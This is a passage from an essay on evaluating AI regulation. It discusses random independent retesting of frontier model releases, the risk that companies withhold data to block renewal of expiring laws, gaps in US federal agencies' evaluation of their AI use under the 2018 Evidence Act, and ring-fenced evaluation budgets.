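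This wouldn't work for a law that covers five frontier developers. A regulator could instead choose at random which of their model releases get a second, independent test. That would show how often the first test missed something, although it couldn't show whether the law as a whole reduced harm.

A company that dislikes a law with an expiry date could withhold data and then argue that there is no evidence for renewing the law. Legislators could prevent this by extending the law automatically for any company that fails to supply the data.

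A legal duty to evaluate isn't enough to ensure that agencies study their use of AI. The US Evidence Act of 2018 requires federal agencies to list important questions about their programmes and plan studies to answer them. Ho and colleagues found that the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications in 2024 that could affect people's rights, but its 2025 evaluation plan mentioned none of them. The Treasury, which has more than 100,000 staff, had fewer than five people working full-time on evaluation.

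The commission behind the Act had recommended letting agencies spend a small share of their programme budgets on evaluation, but Congress left this out. A 1993 law tied agencies' budgets to their performance, and some agencies responded by setting targets they knew they could meet. An AI law that expires in four years should therefore set aside money for its own evaluation from the start, and someone other than the agency that enforces it should choose the measure of success.
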